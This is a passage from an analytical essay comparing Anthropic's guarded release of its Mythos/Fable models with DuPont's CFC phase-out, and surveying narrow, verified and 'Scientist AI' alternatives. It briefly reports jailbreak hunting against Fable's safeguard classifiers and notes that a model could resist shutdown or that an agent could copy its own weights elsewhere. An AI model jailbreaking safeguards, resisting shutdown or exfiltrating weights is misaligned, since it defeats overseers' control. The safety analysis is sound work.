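Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and AIxploria reports that Anthropic did not charge Fable's price for diverted requests. These figures allow a rough estimate of what the safeguards cost Anthropic. If 5 percent of sessions went entirely to Opus, at half the price, and were the same size as the rest, Anthropic would lose 2.5 percent of Fable's revenue. The true loss from diversions is probably smaller, because a diverted session may involve only one or two blocked requests. But the estimate leaves out lost sales to security firms and biologists who decided not to buy Fable.

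The June order cost Anthropic far more than the diversions. It left customers with Opus for 19 days, equivalent to diverting 5 percent of sessions for 380 days. If Anthropic thinks weaker safeguards would bring another such order, it has a good financial reason to keep them strong.

There is less evidence on profit, and a model that sells for twice as much may also cost more to run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Fable was on sale for only three days of that period, so nearly all the money came from other models, but the cash flow does show that Anthropic could afford to hold Mythos back. The company's growth slowed in the third quarter, Fable's first full quarter on sale. The growth figure covers every product, so it doesn't show that Fable sold badly, but it doesn't suggest that the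 guarded model was an immediate financial success either.

### What rivals sold

By 14 May, five weeks after the restriction, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI's review gives reason for caution, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both companies' models scored close to the maximum. On newer, harder tests, the finished Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But Epoch AI mainly compared it with the ordinary GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5-Cyber may have been closer.

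OpenAI offered the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public. Axios reported that companies and governments were clamouring for access to the strongest hacking models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI also limited access to its specialized version.

By November the level of cyberattack capability that had alarmed Anthropic in April was no longer exceptional. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a series of steps in a simulated attack, Mythos Preview scored 29 percent, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76 percent for Mythos 5.2. Even Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less powerful line, scored 68 percent with its safeguards off. The laboratories use different tasks, so small differences between companies' scores mean little, but GPT-6 Cyber's score is more than twice Mythos Preview's. This fits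 Epoch AI's trend, which implied that ordinary progress would reach Mythos Preview's level by about November.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for a restriction because users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI cites a startup, AISLE, which reports that small open models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Kimi K2.7, from an open-weight family, matched Fable on the flaws in the Amazon report. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and the Amazon report included only one exploit, which much weaker models could also write. These results show that open models had some of the same skills by June, but they don't show that open models had caught up with Mythos at writing difficult exploits.

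### How far the DuPont comparison holds

Fable is in some ways a better substitute than DuPont had. DuPont expected its CFC replacements to cost far more than CFCs and to require years of work by customers. Fable costs the same as Mythos 5, and programmers can use it the same way. It was also on sale nine weeks after Anthropic announced the restriction.

Unlike DuPont, Anthropic didn't need a rule to create its market. Fable was better at programming and office work than any model the company had sold to the public before, so customers had a reason to pay twice the price of Opus even though competitors could still sell whatever they liked. Customers were paying for Fable's ability, and the safeguards came with it. But if a rival offered an equally capable model with fewer interruptions, Anthropic would start to lose customers because of the safeguards.

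The comparison with HFCs is weakest on the danger itself, since no mistake by a customer can make an HFC destroy ozone. Fable is closer to a CFC in a refrigerator designed never to leak, because it has all of Mythos's hacking ability and only the safeguards keep users from it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, likewise notes that Anthropic separated the products' access and safety controls from the core model and did not reduce what the model can do.

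Such a design may work well. Testers in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one, and selling Fable more widely lets more people try.

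Anthropic can also change the restriction at any time, and has. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that from September the public version could search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. This and other changes cut hacking-related interruptions by about 60 percent. In October the company opened its most capable models, with three levels of access, to security professionals who pass its checks. These changes answered the complaints of people like Lee, and blocking searches for flaws protected few people once other models could search for them too. But the changes also won back customers, so Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favored them. Unlike DuPont, which had new factories in 1995, Anthropic has made no investment that would lose its value if it switched off the classifiers and went back to selling the dangerous version.

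Since June, however, Anthropic has not been entirely free to decide. It needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5, and in September only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 while the company discussed wider access with officials. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company's filing for investors lists its conflict with the Trump administration as a business risk. Anthropic's conduct after 12 June is therefore poor evidence of what it would do voluntarily. The April restriction and Fable's original safeguards are better evidence because both came before the order.

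In April Anthropic did not yet have a guarded version that it was willing to sell. It was developing the safeguards and planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. DuPont had likewise promised to give up CFCs while its best replacement was still in toxicity tests. Neither company had a finished substitute when it announced its restraint, but both expected one, and Anthropic waited only nine weeks. Its April decision is therefore weak evidence of how long it would have kept Mythos from the public if the safeguards had failed.

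## Narrow and verified AI systems as the safer product

Claude Fable 5, the guarded version of Anthropic's Mythos, still has Mythos's dangerous abilities and relies on safeguards to keep people from using them. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars, has no chlorine to release. The AI equivalent of HFC-134a might be a narrow system, which never acquires abilities outside its task, or a verified system, whose developers have proved mathematically that it will stay within certain limits.

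### What made HFC-134a work commercially

HFC-134a boils at about −26°C, close to CFC-12's −30°C, so it could replace CFC-12 in similar equipment. Its buyers were the same makers of refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont expected a higher margin on it because few companies could make it, and the work drew on DuPont's existing skills in fluorine chemistry. But compressors needed a different oil, and the margin depended on a treaty that took CFC-12 off the market.

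DuPont was also lucky in the chemistry, because refrigerator makers wanted a non-toxic gas that boiled at the right temperature and didn't need it to contain chlorine. Chemists could take the chlorine out and still have a coolant. AI customers, however, often pay for the dangerous ability itself. For example, a model that can find flaws in a large program so that its owner can fix them can also find them for an attacker.

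### Specialised products in biology and medicine

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a good place to look for an AI version of HFC-134a because it owns both frontier models and one of the most successful narrow systems. That narrow system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and another Alphabet company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to design drugs. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced partnerships in which Eli Lilly and Novartis would pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research met its goals. The upfront payments equal about 0.03 percent of Alphabet's 2022 revenue.

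Alphabet clearly has the skills for this business, and the margins may turn out to be high. But AlphaFold doesn't do the same job as a general model. A drug company that hires Isomorphic still needs something to summarize its documents and write its software, so Alphabet can sell it both products. Selling general models therefore probably takes almost no revenue from Isomorphic, and owning Isomorphic gives Alphabet little reason for restraint. Google launched Bard in 2023 even though Alphabet had owned AlphaFold since 2018.

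OpenAI sells a specialised product too. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a model tuned to reason about molecules, genes and disease, review the literature and plan experiments. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that it can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It had the highest score of any available model on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, but in another test it beat GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on only six of eleven tasks. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it also beat GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a life-science benchmark that did not rank Anthropic's models.

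GPT-Rosalind is closer to a general model with extra training than to a narrow system. It is also especially good at biology, which worries safety researchers because knowledge that helps to design a medicine can also help to design a weapon. Specialising makes a product safer only if the danger lies outside its specialty. A biology model is therefore a poor substitute for a general model if the main fear is biological weapons, but it might be a good one if the main fear is hacking, provided that it cannot hack.

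Microsoft has described its plans in terms closer to a substitute. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a programme to build "humanist superintelligence", very capable systems that work on particular problems and stay under human control. Medical diagnosis was one of the first goals. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases. Doctors working without their usual reference materials averaged 20 percent.

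But MAI-DxO works by coordinating general language models, so it is not a separate technology in the way that HFC-134a was. It got its best result with OpenAI's o3. If Microsoft gave up general models, its medical product would lose the part that does most of the reasoning. Microsoft also earns money from general models, both its own and OpenAI's, and the humanist programme did not commit it to stop selling them.

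### General models move into specialist work

The ozone treaty protected DuPont's replacements from competition with cheap CFCs. Narrow AI systems have no such protection from general models, which are getting better at the same tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code.

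One task was to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs and found that 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had reported 19 percent. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about nine of GPT-6.2's designs to find one that binds, compared with about five of RFdiffusion's.

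The two figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one of the five targets, the immune protein IL-17A, while another target had only one.

OpenAI's models did better in tests run entirely on computers:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
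|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7 percent came from an unreleased OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. OpenAI also warned that its models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks. The models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Specialized systems therefore still had an advantage in late 2026, but it was much smaller than a company would want before building its business on them.

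Onava also ran a test that started from antibodies already known to work. Of 182 redesigned sequences for the loops that attach to the target, 128 still bound to it. A drug company might pay for that kind of improvement now, and could get it from a general model that its staff already use for other work.

General models can also rebuild narrow ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this general OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and designing proteins. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous biology, so ordinary customers might not get the same results. But if a customer's general model can recreate a specialised tool, the tool's owner will struggle to charge much for it.

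For now, general and narrow models often work together. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude designed binding proteins by running open-source specialised models, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. Claude later rewrote more than 30 such models in under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. If that speed-up applied to all of the computing, work that used the full $10,000 would cost about $2,500.

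This makes narrow systems more useful, but it doesn't make them better as substitutes that a firm could own. The University of Washington gives RFdiffusion away, so it resembles propane, which nobody holds a patent on. Anthropic can earn money from a general model that operates these free tools, and that model becomes more valuable as the tools improve.

### Proposals to build narrow systems instead

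Some researchers want governments to do for narrow AI what the ozone treaty did for HFCs. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, argues that AI is most dangerous when one system combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Other developers could keep making narrow systems but could not train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The facility would start with narrow scientific systems that extend what AlphaFold can do, and share the results with member countries.

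Hausenloy and colleagues expect unsafe AI systems to win in open competition. Safer designs carry a "safety tax" because giving a system more computing power and direct internet access makes it more capable and easier to sell. CFC substitutes faced the same disadvantage before 1987.

An invented example shows when developers might support such a ban. A general model costs 40 to build and earns 10 in each of ten markets, for a profit of 60. A narrow system costs 8 to build and serves one market, where it earns 10 if general models compete with it and 15 if they are banned. Ten narrow systems would make a profit of 20 without the ban and 70 with it. A developer would gain from the ban if narrow systems could serve nine of the ten markets, for a profit of 63, but not if they could serve only eight, for a profit of 56. Much office work mixes writing, calculation and programming in ways that don't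 divide neatly into markets, so real developers may expect narrow systems to serve well under nine-tenths of their markets.

MAGIC would also give a public consortium control of the most advanced systems. DuPont kept control of its processes under the ozone treaty, but today's leading developers would lose their general models and would not own the frontier systems that replaced them, so they would have much less reason to lobby for MAGIC.

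Another proposal would leave developers with more to sell, because people could go on using AI that already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the models OpenAI gave away in 2025, took about five times as many operations as the ban would allow.

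If so, the main substitute under the treaty might be existing general models. These would hold their value better than when one company pauses alone, because competitors would have to stop too. Developers could keep earning from these models but would lose the growth their investors are paying for. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and impose costs on industry.

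### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, researchers including David Dalrymple and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio set out "guaranteed safe AI," a general approach to verified systems. It has three parts, which an example such as an AI system that controls an electricity grid can illustrate.

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the grid responds to each action the controller can take, including how uncertain that response is.
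- The *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. It might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
- The *verifier* checks a proof that the controller will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the chance of failure is below some limit.

If the proof fails, the operators don't switch the controller on. They don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because checking it is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that experts can verify separately.

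The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out the chance that a storm cuts two cables at once, the proof doesn't cover that storm. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their logic holds, even though they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in saying that customers still need experts.

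Engineers have good equations for electricity grids, but nobody has equations for how a worried patient will react to a chatbot's advice, or a mathematical definition of "harmless" that would cover everything a general model might write. Guaranteed safe AI therefore suits jobs with clear physical limits, such as running a grid or a medical device. The customers for those jobs are mostly not the people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude, and they don't use general models to run grids today.

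Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, to develop this approach. Frontier models would help experts build the world models and write the proofs, and the result would be a specialised system with a guarantee. Building the verified product would therefore depend on the general one. ARIA is a public funder and has no frontier model to withdraw.

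### Scientist AI and LawZero

In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues also proposed "Scientist AI," a system meant to understand the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

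Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. He hopes it will speed up research and also act as a safeguard on other AI systems. For example, before an AI agent ran a piece of code, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the code if that chance was too high.

As a replacement for frontier models, Scientist AI would lack the ability to act, which many customers want. A business that used it to help fix software would get advice, but its staff would still have to make the fixes. Users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to succeed and having another program carry out the answer, but that would bring back much of the danger.

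It would have a better market as a guard, because the developers of frontier models would be its customers. Anthropic already pays for something similar when it runs classifiers on every exchange with Fable. But a good guard makes a dangerous model easier to sell, so it would help developers release more powerful agents safely rather than give them a different product to sell.

LawZero cannot show restraint in the sense used here, because it has no dangerous product to give up. It is more like Greenpeace, which promoted hydrocarbon refrigerators without owning a refrigerator business, than like DuPont. Greenpeace succeeded because the new refrigerators did the same job and customers liked them. LawZero would need frontier developers' customers to see its design the same way.

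### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Frontier developers have made much faster progress in verifying ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did this with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

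All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing can find a crash but can't rule one out, because even a 100-byte input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into mathematical statements about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), proving one of these statements means showing that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq accepted them. Claude also found and fixed bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

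The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that it produced 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library. No human could read that much, so confidence in the result depends on the checker and on the statements it checked.

Those statements cover only the 239 places where the tests pass data into the libraries, and they assume a simplified Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and one task running at a time. A library could meet them all and still give wrong answers, as long as it didn't crash.

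Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties of a single program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. They showed, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to get right. That is 0.4 percent of the total, but it is still a lot to check for mistakes.

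None of this makes Claude or any other AI model a verified system. Programmers write software as explicit instructions, and "does not crash" has an exact meaning. A language model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can define mathematically what it would mean for a model not to deceive its users. Researchers can prove modest facts about small neural networks, such as that a slight change to a picture won't change how the network labels it, but they have no comparable proofs for frontier models. Claude's proofs are trustworthy because Rocq checked them, so they would be just as valid if Claude were dishonest.

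Verified software makes hacking models less dangerous by leaving them fewer flaws to exploit. It is closer to sunscreen than to HFC-134a, because it protects potential victims but leaves the source of the danger in place. It may also weaken the case for restraint, since Anthropic would have little reason to keep Mythos from the public if the world's important software had no exploitable flaws. Developers also need their strongest models to write the proofs, so demand for verified software adds to demand for frontier models.

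### Who owns the candidates

| Candidate | Owner | Does the owner build general models? | How it relates to general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and Isomorphic's drug design | Alphabet | Yes | Does a different job |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Yes | Is one, with extra training |
| MAI-DxO | Microsoft | Yes, and sells OpenAI's | Runs on them |
| RFdiffusion | University of Washington | No | Is a free tool that they can operate |
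| Scientist AI | LawZero | No | Could guard them |
| Verified controllers | Teams that ARIA funds | Mostly no | Needs their help to build |
| Software proofs | Anthropic with Theorem; Google DeepMind | Yes, except Theorem | Needs them to write the proofs |

DuPont could close its CFC plants and still make HFC-134a. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic could not keep the products listed beside their names if they gave up general models. Alphabet could probably keep AlphaFold, but it would replace very little of the income from Alphabet's general models.

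This could change if a narrow system became good enough to run without a general model and valuable enough to support a large company. Drug design is the most likely field, because a single successful medicine can earn billions of dollars a year. Even then, the company would have a reason to support limits on general models only if those models were taking its customers, which OpenAI's protein results suggest may soon happen.

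### The dispute over the ozone precedent

People who worry about AI disagree about what made the ozone treaty succeed, which partly determines whether AI needs an equivalent of HFC-134a. The Future of Life Institute gave its 2021 award to three people who helped save the ozone layer, including the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, whom it interviewed in *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*. In *From Ozone to AI*, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, calls the belief that technology follows a fixed path "a spell" and presents the treaty as evidence that people can change the course of AI.

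On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Solomon says that about 25 countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first and that the early limits were mild. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the Center for Humane Technology's page for the episode, overstates the initial support, saying that representatives of all 198 member nations signed in Montreal in 1987. Solomon's account is more encouraging for AI, because a small group of countries can start with a weak agreement and tighten it later. The group has to include nearly all the producers, though, as it did with CFCs.

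Critics reply that ozone was an unusually easy problem. When Tom Dlal celebrated the treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter objected that the treaty was a poor guide to AI or climate change because the CFC industry was very concentrated, with few plants, and could switch technologies easily. Others answered that the treaty had still taken international cooperation, and that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country. One of them thought governments could fairly easily pause those laboratories for a while.

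The reply about concentration was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. But most treaties require agreement among far more than two countries, and the factories that make advanced AI chips are few and easy to find.

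The claim that CFCs were easy to replace relies heavily on hindsight. Solomon calls the story that companies had substitutes "in their back pocket" an urban myth, which is consistent with Dugoua's patent evidence. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) concludes that what industry called impossible became straightforward once regulation had made the old product unmarketable. "Straightforward" is an overstatement, given the years of toxicity testing, but most of the work did come after the regulation.

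If the same is true of AI, the lack of a good substitute today is a weak argument against limits. One of the podcast's hosts said that AI companies have no incentive to look for a safer path until someone pressures them, and Solomon agreed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), she traced the pressure on CFC makers to American shoppers, whose move away from spray cans destroyed a market and gave the industry a motive to look for alternatives.

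AI researchers would begin that search knowing less than the chemists did. Chemists knew from the start which molecules might replace CFCs, and toxicologists knew how to test them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer AI architectures, and that none of the designs they mention can compete with ordinary models given more computing. There is also no agreed test for showing that a new design is safe. Even if a rule funded the search, researchers might not find anything.

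Solomon herself doubts the comparison for another reason. CFCs did not earn their makers much, so the companies did not fight very hard to keep them, whereas AI companies are thinking about "the enormous amounts of money that they see available to be made." Jehn (2026) makes a related point about why the treaty's lessons are also hard to apply to climate change. CFCs were one product among many for their makers, while an oil company without oil has almost nothing left. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic resemble oil companies, because they get nearly all of their revenue from general models, and Alphabet and Microsoft are somewhere between them and DuPont.

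A second host suggested that China might move first by banning uncontrollable AI at home, which would make it easier for other countries to follow. The American ban on CFC spray cans gives this idea mixed support. European governments did not follow it, but the ban left DuPont wanting a rule that covered everyone.

Solomon also proposed asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. CFCs that reached the air in 1987 will go on destroying ozone for decades. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct some mistakes within hours, which no chemical producer could do. But once a developer has published a model's weights, or an agent has copied them elsewhere, the developer can't recall them, just as DuPont couldn't recall the gas already in the stratosphere.
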